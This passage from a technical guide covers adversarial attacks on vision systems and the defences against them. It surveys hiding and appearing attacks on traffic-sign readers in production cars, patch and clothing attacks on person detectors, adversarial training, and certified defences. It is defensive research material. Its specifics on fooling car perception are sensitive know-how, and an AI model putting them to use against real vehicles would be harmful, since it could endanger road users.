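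Other attacks can lower that figure further. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack made for diffusion cleaners, reduced two of them to 0%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because DiffBreak makes smooth, natural-looking changes that don't keep to the usual per-pixel limit. But a real attacker has no reason to keep to that limit either.

Defences that use randomness also need repeated trials, because the system can get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next. If the tester stops at the first wrong answer, errors caused by chance count as successful attacks. Too few runs can make a defence look more or less robust than it is. When Du and colleagues averaged 50 runs instead of using one, the robust accuracy they measured fell from 45.7% to 42.8% under their own attack and rose from 55.5% to 61.6% under an older one.

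A team should run both standard and adaptive attacks and report the lower score, because the adaptive attack is not always the stronger one. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a system that looks for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. On clean images from one collection, the system scored 97.7%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A standard attack cut this to 76.2% and an adaptive one to 67.1%. On a second collection, the standard attack did slightly more damage, leaving a score of 61.8%, compared with 62.5% after the adaptive attack.

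All this takes expert time, which is one reason developers skip it. Published code often doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues found 211 defence papers with code available but got only 46 of them working. They also asked AI agents to break the defences, and in March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so a team should expect attackers to automate more of this work.

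### From printed signs to production cars

A printed attack has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Zheng and colleagues tested 30 printed patches and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. Most defences that did well on digital images also did well against the printed patches, but one of the best on digital images fell behind many of the others because it mistook people for patches.

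Filming a printed sign still does not test the rest of the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the commercial sign readers in four cars they had borrowed or rented, all 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

The researchers chose three published hiding attacks that had already fooled models other than the ones used to prepare them: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). RP2 is the stop-sign sticker attack that hid signs from YOLO v2. None of the three had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them after consulting the original developers. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

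One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

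The cars recognised the clean signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 prepared on Faster R-CNN and SIB prepared on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The earlier figures also did not predict which attack would do best. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but one version fooled one of the cars every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

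With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about 6% of tests, so one or two of the 28 zeros could be luck. Wang and colleagues considered this unlikely because each run gives the car many chances to see the sign. They add that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change completely.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

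The researchers suspected that the cars stored signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved every time as though the sign were still there. They kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took, whereas the trackers described earlier drop an object within a few seconds.

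This helps a car resist attacks that hide a sign but makes false signs more dangerous, because a single detection is enough for the car to register a sign.

Divide the approach to the sign into m segments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. Let x be the chance that the attack works in any one segment, and assume that the segments are independent. A hiding attack has to work in all of them:

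P(hide) = x × x × … × x = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of that is (1 − x)^m, so

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the model in each frame, independently of the other frames. Over five frames, a hiding attack that must fool the model in every frame succeeds 3.1% of the time, while an appearing attack that needs to fool it in only one succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%.

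Real attacks work better at some distances than at others. Wang and colleagues measured RP2 against the model used to prepare it:

| Distance from sign | Frames in which the sign was hidden |
|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% |

The attack's success rate averages 56.8% across six distance ranges, but its overall success rate is only 0.65%. Once the car detects the sign, it keeps it in memory, so the attack must succeed in every range. Between 5 and 10 metres, the car detects the sign 90% of the time. The overall rate is the product of the six individual rates.

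That calculation gives the car exactly six chances to store the sign, one for each 5 metres. The real number depends on its speed and on how long it needs:

m = distance ÷ (speed × time needed to store a sign)

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If it takes one second to store a sign, it gets only about two chances, and the formula gives a success rate of roughly 15%. If it takes half a second, the rate is about 2%. The researchers didn't know the true time, only that one second was enough, so they averaged over twenty possible times from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The average was their published figure of 6.6%.

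By the same method, FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's appearing version looked much weaker than its hiding version when judged frame by frame, but was much stronger, at 87.6%, when memory was included. This supports ranking the false stop sign first in the threat table and fits DiffSign's success on two production cars.

The formulas assume that segments are independent, but a sticker that worked a moment ago will probably keep working in the same light. In that case, x^m underestimates how easy hiding is, and the formula for appearing overestimates how easy appearing is.

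Memory is also only a possible explanation for the road results. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory, and they all failed on the only car without it. Something else must have protected the car without memory, perhaps a model very different from the two public detectors.

The slow driving also matters because a car at 5 miles per hour takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives it six times as many chances to store the sign as it would have at 30 miles per hour. If memory did stop the attacks, some that failed on the roof might work at normal speed. The 28 failures are good evidence that published hiding attacks don't transfer easily to commercial cars, but weaker evidence of how a car would respond to them on a real street.

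### Testing with generated images

Road tests are too slow to cover every combination of weather, lighting and unexpected objects. Image editors can produce thousands of such scenes from photographs a team already has.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to predict how often a robot arm that picks up objects will fail in new conditions. The method doesn't require running the arm in those conditions. The researchers used an image generator to edit photographs from the robot's cameras to show twelve changes, such as blue lighting, a person standing nearby or a table at a different height. They then compared the robot's internal representation of each edited picture with its representations of familiar scenes. If the two were too far apart, they counted the picture as a predicted failure.

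Across more than 500 real trials of two control programs, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. This is accurate enough to find the worst conditions, but not to certify a robot. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the table height cut one program's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

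The method covers only natural changes. An attacker looks for the specific pattern that causes a failure, and a plausible-looking edit is unlikely to contain it. The method also misses changes that don't show up in camera images, such as an increase in an object's weight.

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four traffic-light detectors on labelled photographs altered in twelve ways with ordinary image-editing software. The detectors lost an average of 39.8% of their mAP on the altered images. On one of the two photo collections, one detector's mAP fell from 61.5% to 42.2%.

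TigAug uses two rules to determine the right answer for each new image. If the edit adds weather or a camera fault, the answer should stay the same, so a red light in the snow is still red. If the edit changes the light itself, the answer should change in the same way. When TigAug turns red to green, it changes every red and green light in the picture so that lights for the same direction still match. It also flips each one over so that the lit lamp is in the right position for its new colour.

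### Checking that an edited image still deserves its label

These rules assume that the lamp is still visible after the edit. If the fog is so thick that nobody could see the lamp, "red" is no longer the right answer, and a detector that reports nothing has performed well.

Two people inspected the TigAug images from one collection, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, motion blur, exposure changes and scaling, and between 32% and 56% for every other transformation. Rotating the lights caused the largest loss of mAP, 63.9%, but at least 32% of those images looked unnatural. Motion blur caused almost the same loss, 63.5%, with few unnatural images, so it is much better evidence of a real weakness. Removing the unnatural images reduced the measured losses.

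Lu and colleagues conclude that teams can use the images without cleaning them by hand, since cleaning made little difference to retrained models. That is reasonable for training. A team that wants to measure a weakness should still clean its test images, and can do so in four steps:

1. Before making the edit, write down the correct answer, including "can't tell" where that applies.
2. Compare the edited picture with the original. Majumdar and colleagues automated this by making four versions of each edit and asking a vision-language model to choose the best, or to reject all four.
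3. Show a sample to at least two people who don't know the intended label, and ask what they see. The automatic check can make the same mistakes as the model under test, so it can't replace this step.
4. Report the results with and without the images that people rejected.

The third step is useful for adversarial examples too. On tiny photographs, a change of 8/255 can alter what a person sees, contrary to the usual assumption. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* shows an image of a house that, after a change within that limit, looks like a road. If the model labels the image a road and people also see a road, the model hasn't made a mistake, and the tester should not count the image as a successful attack.

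## Training the model on attacked images

The most direct way to harden a model is adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that it was among the few defences that still worked after researchers broke a series of others in 2018. However, it takes a lot of computation and protects best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training.

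### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

θ stands for the model's weights, and the average runs over the training images. The inner problem is the attacker's formula from the first section. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked image instead of the clean one. If training could make the inner maximum tiny for an image, no change within the budget would fool the model on that image. For a large network, finding the exact maximum is impractical, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD).

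The program works on a batch, a small group of images, and each training step goes like this:

1. Give every image in the batch a random change within the budget.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has gone past the budget, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
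5. Run the model on the attacked images and adjust its weights to lower the loss.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, each attack step is 2/255, the number of steps K is 7, and there is no random start. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the gradient points up at every step except the fourth, the first six steps take the pixel to 102, 104, 106, 104, 106 and 108. The seventh would take it to 110, which is over the budget, so the program sets it back to 108.

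In the stop sign example from the first section, an attack cut the model's confidence from 95% to 5%. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 0.05 for the clean image and 3.0 for the attacked one. Training on the attacked image therefore changes the weights far more. The old attack was made for the old weights, so the program has to make a new one at every step.

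Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD gets close to the maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same. This suggests that other attacks using the gradient won't do much better, although it can't rule out a rare, much worse change that PGD misses. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images, which matters for the small models that run in cars and drones.

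### The cost of K attack steps

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each weight update, and each attack step adds another pair. Training with K attack steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as long, or about eight times as long for K = 7. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured an increase of about seven times, from 780 minutes to 5,418.

A single large attack step would cut the multiplier to two, but models trained that way resist only single-step attacks and fail against PGD. *SORA* (2026), which studies faster adversarial training, calls this catastrophic overfitting. The failure is easy to miss because the model scores well against the attack used in training.

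Shafahi and colleagues found a way to take several attack steps with less computation. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the image, but ordinary adversarial training uses only one of them each time. Their "free" method uses both to update the weights and the attack at once. It replays each batch m times so that the attack builds up, and runs through the whole training set 1/m as many times to keep the total number of passes the same. The finished attack from one batch also becomes the starting point for the next.

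These are their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Free, 2 replays | 816 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| Free, 8 replays | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Free, 10 replays | 785 | 83.9% | 46.3% |

With eight replays, the free method matched the slower one in about a seventh of the time. Ten replays lowered clean accuracy further without improving robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the free method took about two days on four graphics processors, while earlier teams had used 53 to 128.

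"Free" adversarial training can still be slow. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that it took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while an efficient ordinary training run takes minutes. The method saves time only on the extra passes for the attack, so a team whose ordinary training is already slow will still have a slow training run.

### Training a detector on patches

An attacker in the street would use something like a printed patch or patterned clothing rather than faint changes across the whole image. Li and colleagues designed Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training (PBCAT) to harden object detectors against these physical attacks.

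During training, PBCAT gives each object in an image a 50% chance of receiving a patch. It places the patch at a random position near the middle of the object's bounding box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to locate the box from the patch, which would be useless on clean images.

The patch is a square whose side is about 28% of the box's diagonal. For a pedestrian in a box 60 pixels wide and 160 high, the diagonal is 171 pixels and the patch is 48 pixels across. PBCAT divides it into 64 squares of 6 by 6 pixels, measures the average size of the gradient in each, and keeps the 32 with the largest averages, where a change affects the loss most. Inside them, a pixel value can change by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. PBCAT then adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 over the whole image.

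PBCAT needs no extra passes to choose the squares, because it has already computed the gradient. Older patch-training methods search for the best position of each patch separately. With ten objects in the image, ten candidate positions and ten attack steps, such a method would need 10 × (10 + 10) = 200 passes for each training step. PBCAT needs one pass per training step when it uses the free method with eight replays.

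Li and colleagues tested the trained detectors on people, with attacks prepared against each detector and its defence. AdvPatch is a printed square held in front of the body. AdvTexture covers the clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers them with something that looks like camouflage. The figures are AP for one detector, Faster R-CNN, and AdvOD is an earlier method that trains only on faint perturbations:

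| Training | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT did not train the detector on clothing attacks, but it still improved detection against them by a large margin. Ten defences that filter the image or adjust the detector without adversarial training all scored 6% or less against both clothing attacks. Even with PBCAT, the detector performs far below its normal level.

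The patches alone contributed surprisingly little. A detector trained only on plain square patches scored 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than one with no defence, and under 2% against the clothing. Adding the faint perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8% but the clothing scores only to 24.9% and 19.5%, which is lower than AdvOD achieved with no patches at all. Choosing the small squares by gradient made most of the difference for clothing. (For the full method, these ablation tests list 63.3% against AdvTexture instead of the 60.2% in the main results.)

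Training with larger patches made the detector less robust, though it might seem the natural way to prepare for attacks printed on clothing. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's side cut AP from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch. AP against AdvCaT changed little. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has nothing left to learn from. The faint perturbation covers a large area without destroying the object.

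On eight NVIDIA 3090 GPUs, training took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN (34 with AdvOD), 38 for FCOS (26 with AdvOD) and 48 for DN-DETR (32 with AdvOD). The increase is 50% for DN-DETR, although Li and colleagues call the increase in training time slight. Most of the extra time comes from choosing patch locations on the CPU, which better software could speed up.

The starting weights are a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues say that successful adversarial training of a detector depends on its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The backbone must already have been adversarially trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. No such backbone was available for the YOLO family, so they left YOLO out. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, avoided this problem by replacing YOLOv8's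 backbone with a standard one. Their adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored only 66% on clean pictures of people, compared with 96% for Faster R-CNN. A team with a YOLO detector may therefore have to train a backbone first or change detectors.

The results also vary by detector. On FCOS, PBCAT scored 55.1% against AdvTexture but only 26.0% against AdvCaT. On DN-DETR, it scored 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. Hardening can also make a detector perform worse under attack. Against AdvPatch, the ordinary version of FCOS had an AP of 53.9%, while the AdvOD version had 29.9%. A team can't assume that a method that works on one detector will work on another.

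### Limiting how sharply outputs can change

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, changed the detector itself so that a small change in the image can't cause a large change in the output. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most C if, for every image x and change δ,

size of [ g(x + δ) − g(x) ] ≤ C × size of δ

When layers follow one another, their constants multiply. If each of ten layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the network may enlarge it by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If no layer can enlarge a change, neither can the network. LipSSD restricts the weights and replaces some standard operations so that nearly every layer meets this condition. It doesn't restrict the part that adjusts the boxes, so the limit doesn't cover the complete detector.

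The tests used digital attacks that limited the total size of the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, an attack that erases detections cut an ordinary detector's mAP from 78.7% to 2.2%, while LipSSD's mAP fell from 56.6% to 37.4%. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, the ordinary detector's mAP fell from 79.8% to 32.7% and LipSSD's only from 76.8% to 75.9%.

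The KITTI result looks so good partly because the attack was weaker. The attack budget was 1 on KITTI and 3 on Pascal VOC, and the KITTI images were much larger. If spread evenly across an image, the Pascal VOC budget would change each pixel value by about 1.5 brightness steps, and the KITTI budget by about a seventh of a step. When the researchers used a different attack on KITTI with a budget of 3, LipSSD's mAP fell to 48.9%, while the ordinary detector's fell to 7.0%.

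LipSSD is most useful when combined with adversarial training. Lébé and colleagues trained an ordinary detector and a less restricted version of LipSSD on the same two attacks. The LipSSD version did slightly worse on those two but better on four attacks that neither had trained on. The largest gain was against an attack that changes labels, where the ordinary detector scored 38.4% and the LipSSD version 53.7%. That is encouraging for signs and lamps, where a wrong label is the main danger.

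LipSSD takes about twice as long to train, but the finished detector runs at normal speed. Its restrictions also rule out ordinary pre-trained weights. None of the reported attacks used a patch, such as a sticker, so the results don't show how LipSSD would handle one.

### Hardening with only a few hundred images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, but a team with a single camera above a street may have only a few hundred labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 780 labelled images for training a car detector. They found adversarial training highly unstable, with bad results even on clean images.

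ARMOR avoids it by using the boxes people have already drawn around the cars. It blacks out everything outside them, so that the detector can't rely on the background, and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. ARMOR doesn't optimise these patches, so making them takes almost no compute.

The model is trained first on ordinary images, then on blacked-out images, and finally on a mixture of both. The mixture is needed because a detector trained on black backgrounds can learn that anything not black is a car. After the second phase, AP on clean images dropped to 64% because of false alarms. The third phase restored it to 100%.

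The attack was a patch on the car's roof. The usual confidence threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. With a patch designed with knowledge of the defence, the detector's average confidence in real cars was 0.62 with ARMOR and 0.14 with ordinary fine-tuning. A stronger version of the attack cut ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the threshold. With printed patches on real cars, prepared without knowledge of the defence, the averages were 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning.

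Comparing confidence scores makes the gap look larger than it may be in practice. Under the patch designed around the defence, AP was 97% for ARMOR and 95% for the ordinary model. AP is calculated across all confidence thresholds, so the ordinary model was still scoring cars higher than almost anything else in the picture. Lowering the threshold might have recovered many of the missed cars on this street without any new training, which makes it a sensible first step. The test pictures also came from the same fixed camera as the training pictures, although ARMOR kept its advantage in a second test with a moving drone over a car park.

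### Learning signs from descriptions

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, used no attacked images. Their method, LAMDA, uses distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. A vision-language model describes each type of sign, such as a red octagon that means stop. A second model turns the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers. While the model that reads signs (the sign reader) trains, LAMDA pulls its internal representation of each picture towards the description of the right sign. LAMDA also teaches the sign reader which names have similar meanings. The car doesn't need either language model after training, so the sign reader runs as fast as before.

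The researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four sign-reading models were tested on each photograph. With ordinary training, they got 6 of 16 readings right, and with LAMDA they got 12 of 16. The test covered only one sign and one attack, and the farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, much less than a car's braking distance at 30 mph.

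In the broader digital tests, LAMDA improved accuracy by 1 to 13 percentage points in all 24 combinations of sign reader, image collection and attack. The attacks were printed patches, shadows and patches of light. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows fell below that of ordinary training, so the content of the descriptions matters.

However, MohajerAnsari and colleagues prepared every attack on other models and left adaptive attacks, which target LAMDA itself, for future work. They also excluded adversarial training from the comparison because they required every method to train only on clean images. LAMDA adds little overhead to a sign reader, but there is no evidence yet that it would stop an attacker who had a copy of the model.

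### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

An attacker can use a different attack from the one the defender trained on. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes existing patch defences as weak against unfamiliar patches and noise. Adversarial training gives some protection against new attacks, but how much depends on how the new attack differs from the one used in training.

**From faint noise to patches and clothing.** Zhang and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector, trained only on faint perturbations, against six attacks. Its average precision (AP) was at least 93% against the two attacks that make faint changes. Its AP was 55% against a patch held in front of the body, 10% against a larger patch on a T-shirt, 29% against AdvTexture and 40% against AdvCaT. Some robustness carried over to visible patterns, but much less when the patch was bigger. Adding a step that blurs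 suspicious areas raised AP against the T-shirt patch from 10% to 62%, so training and filtering can work together.

A hardened model can appear robust to a new kind of attack because the attack was designed for a different model. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed clothing patterns with almost no restrictions on their appearance. A detector hardened by training on faint noise had an AP of 62.7% against clothing designed for an undefended detector, but 6.0% against clothing designed for the hardened detector itself. They then had both outfits made and filmed people turning in them. The outfit designed for the undefended detector hid the wearer from the hardened one in 5.5% of frames, while the outfit designed for the hardened detector did so in 76.6%.

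PBCAT's results of 60.2% and 56.4% are strong evidence because the attacks targeted PBCAT itself. But AdvTexture's patterns have to repeat and AdvCaT's have to look like camouflage, so a less constrained pattern might be more effective. Li and colleagues also report that PBCAT detected people in most frames of four videos of adversarial clothing, but those videos came from the attacks' original developers, so the clothing was not designed to beat PBCAT.

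The evidence on how adversarial training affects robustness to shadow and light attacks is mostly indirect. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests, compressing images as JPEGs raised one sign reader's accuracy by 8.7 points against printed patches but lowered it by 11.8 points under shadows. Training with random blur and noise lowered the same reader's accuracy under shadows by 12.6 points. Neither method is adversarial training, but both show that a defense against one kind of attack can increase the damage from another.

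Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained image classifiers on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The classifiers were robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns with new colours. The obvious remedy is to train on more colours, but a model that reads traffic lights has to recognise the lamp's colour, so its training images must vary the colours around the lamp without changing the lamp itself.

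Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing models on a range of attacks that need no knowledge of the model. After separating the effects of model size and training data, they found that a model with ten times as many parameters had an attack success rate about 12.5 percentage points lower, compared with only about half a point for ten times as much training data. The models also differed in design and data quality, so the comparison doesn't prove that size was the cause. But it suggests that collecting more pictures of the same kind helps much less than starting with a better model.

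PBCAT scored 86.3% against patches designed to look like ordinary pictures, compared with 54.4% for the undefended detector. The patches targeted the undefended detector rather than PBCAT, so this test has the same weakness as the easier clothing test. Ma and colleagues warn that DiffSign's natural look hampers defences that search for the typical features of a patch. Adversarial training has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on those features.

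But DiffSign is an appearing attack, while PBCAT puts its patches only on real objects and teaches the detector to keep finding those objects. A detector trained this way to find stop signs might even report false ones more often. For the car whose top-ranked threat is a fake stop sign, the training set should also include attack pictures on walls and billboards, labeled "no sign". PBCAT's results don't show how well that would work.

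### Choosing the settings

A team setting up adversarial training has to choose the attack type, budget, patch size, share of clean images and starting weights. Before training, it should set aside at least one kind of attack that the model will never train on, because testing only on the training attack would miss most mistakes. After training, it should regenerate every test attack against the new weights.

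The starting values below come mainly from PBCAT's settings for Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues used different values for other detectors, so these may need adjusting. The warning signs are based on the results above and general engineering judgement.

| Choice | Starting point | Signs that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | The top threats in the threat model, plus faint noise over the whole image, with eight replays | The model resists the training attack but fails on the one set aside, or resists single-step attacks but fails against 20 steps |
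| Budget | 4/255 over the whole image and 64/255 inside patches | Too low: accuracy collapses just above the training budget. Too high: the training loss stops falling and clean accuracy drops |
| Patch size | A side of about 28% of the box's diagonal, using half of the small squares | Too small: larger patches still hide objects. Too large: AP falls even against small patches |
| Share of clean images | No patch on half of the objects | Too low: the detector misses ordinary objects. Too high: AP under attack barely improves |
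| Starting weights | A backbone that has already been through adversarial training | Clean AP stays far below the ordinary detector's, or AP against clothing stays near zero after a full training run |

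## Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

An adversarially trained model may still fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular image, that no patch up to a stated size can change the system's answer, wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever they print on it. The proof holds even if the attacker has the model and knows the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof works. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while tests with real attacks give an upper limit.

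The proof covers only the attack it assumes, which in most work is one square patch filling about 2% of the image. It does not cover a larger patch, several stickers spread across a sign, altered lighting, or a sign that has been replaced entirely.

### Double masking on a small grid

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, introduced the best-known method, double masking, which works with any image classifier.

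For example, an attacker might be able to place a 2-by-2-pixel patch anywhere in a 6-by-6-pixel picture of a stop sign. The defender has nine masks, each a blank 3-by-3 square, which start at columns 1, 3 and 4 and at rows 1, 3 and 4. The patch can go in 25 places, and in each of them at least one mask hides it completely.

The defence works like this:

1. Put each mask on the picture in turn and classify the nine results. If all nine answers agree, return that answer.
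2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different answer, leave it on and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask answers match the first mask's answer, return it.
4. If no answer passes that check, return the most common answer from step 1.

To certify a clean picture, the team tries each of the 9 masks alone and each of the 36 pairs, for a total of 45 versions. If the classifier outputs "stop" for all 45, no 2-by-2 patch can change the defended system's answer.

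To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch to that picture. At least one mask, the "good" one, hides the patch completely. With it on, the patched picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the answer is "stop". That rules out a wrong answer at every exit:

- **Step 1:** The good mask gives "stop", so nine matching answers must all be "stop".
- **Step 3:** One of the second masks is the good one. It gives "stop", so a wrong answer can't get full agreement.
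- **Step 4:** If the most common answer is wrong, step 3 also checks the good mask's "stop". The patch is already hidden, so every second mask gives "stop" too, and the defence returns it before reaching step 4.

If the patch sits in the exact centre, only the middle mask hides it, and the attacker may be able to turn the other eight answers into "speed limit 45". A simple vote would then go 8 to 1 for the wrong sign. Double masking still returns "stop", using 17 runs of the classifier.

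### Results on ordinary photographs

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with 36 masks and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of the image. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model, and certified accuracy was 62.1%. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one that filled a quarter of the image. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a smaller test, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches.

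Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure since then in *CertMask*, with 75.5% certified and 84.5% clean accuracy at the same patch size and only one round of masking. They arrange the masks so that each possible patch is hidden by exactly six of them. If the answers disagree, CertMask returns an answer that appears exactly six times, or the most common answer if there isn't one.

The paper's theorems establish where the masks must go, but not that the voting rule is safe. An attacker may still influence pictures in which a mask hides only part of the patch. If the model also labels one of those "stop", the right answer appears seven times instead of six, and CertMask falls back on the most common answer, which could be wrong. Without a proof that the voting rule is safe, 75.5% is not a proven lower limit. The best earlier figure that Lyu and colleagues cite for this kind of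 model is 64.9%.

One round isn't necessarily faster either. By the paper's formula, these settings need 1,176 masks per image, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 runs.

### Pictures that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels, but a car on the road has neither labels nor a way to check whether an image is clean. If a patch fools the undefended classifier, PatchCleanser may still recover the right answer, but it can't certify that answer from the patched image.

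*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using up to four masks at once. It looks for a mask with which the model gives the same answer whichever three masks are added. If it finds one, no further patch could change the answer. The clean original differs from the patched picture by only one patch, so it must have the same answer.

On ImageNet pictures with real attack patches that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert certified the right answer for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. An earlier masking defence certified none. However, MRCert's extra masks lower its certified accuracy on clean pictures, which was 39.5% for a 32-pixel patch, compared with 53.4% for the earlier defence.

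Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain, an alarm instead of the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this guarantee to some images that the model misclassifies. An older alarm method reached 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet in tests by Xiang and colleagues, well above PatchCleanser. But an attacker can set off the alarm at will, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

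### Voting over noisy copies

Masks work against stickers, but for faint changes across the whole image, the standard proof is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely affects which noisy copies are likely, so the share of copies that get each answer can't change much.

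Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote, which must be above one half. The answer can't change as long as the attacker's total change is smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% gives 0 and 90% gives 1.28. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as in the LipSSD tests.

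Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 930 of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "stop". Allowing for luck in the noise, the software can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 90%. The certified radius is then

R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius allows a change of about a fifth of a brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, more than five times the radius, so this certificate is useless against a sticker. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

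A version for patches shows the classifier one strip of the picture at a time and takes a vote. A small patch can touch only a few strips, so it can change only a few votes. But each strip contains little information. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of MRCert, a leading defence of this kind scored 71.4% on clean ImageNet pictures, about ten points below MRCert.

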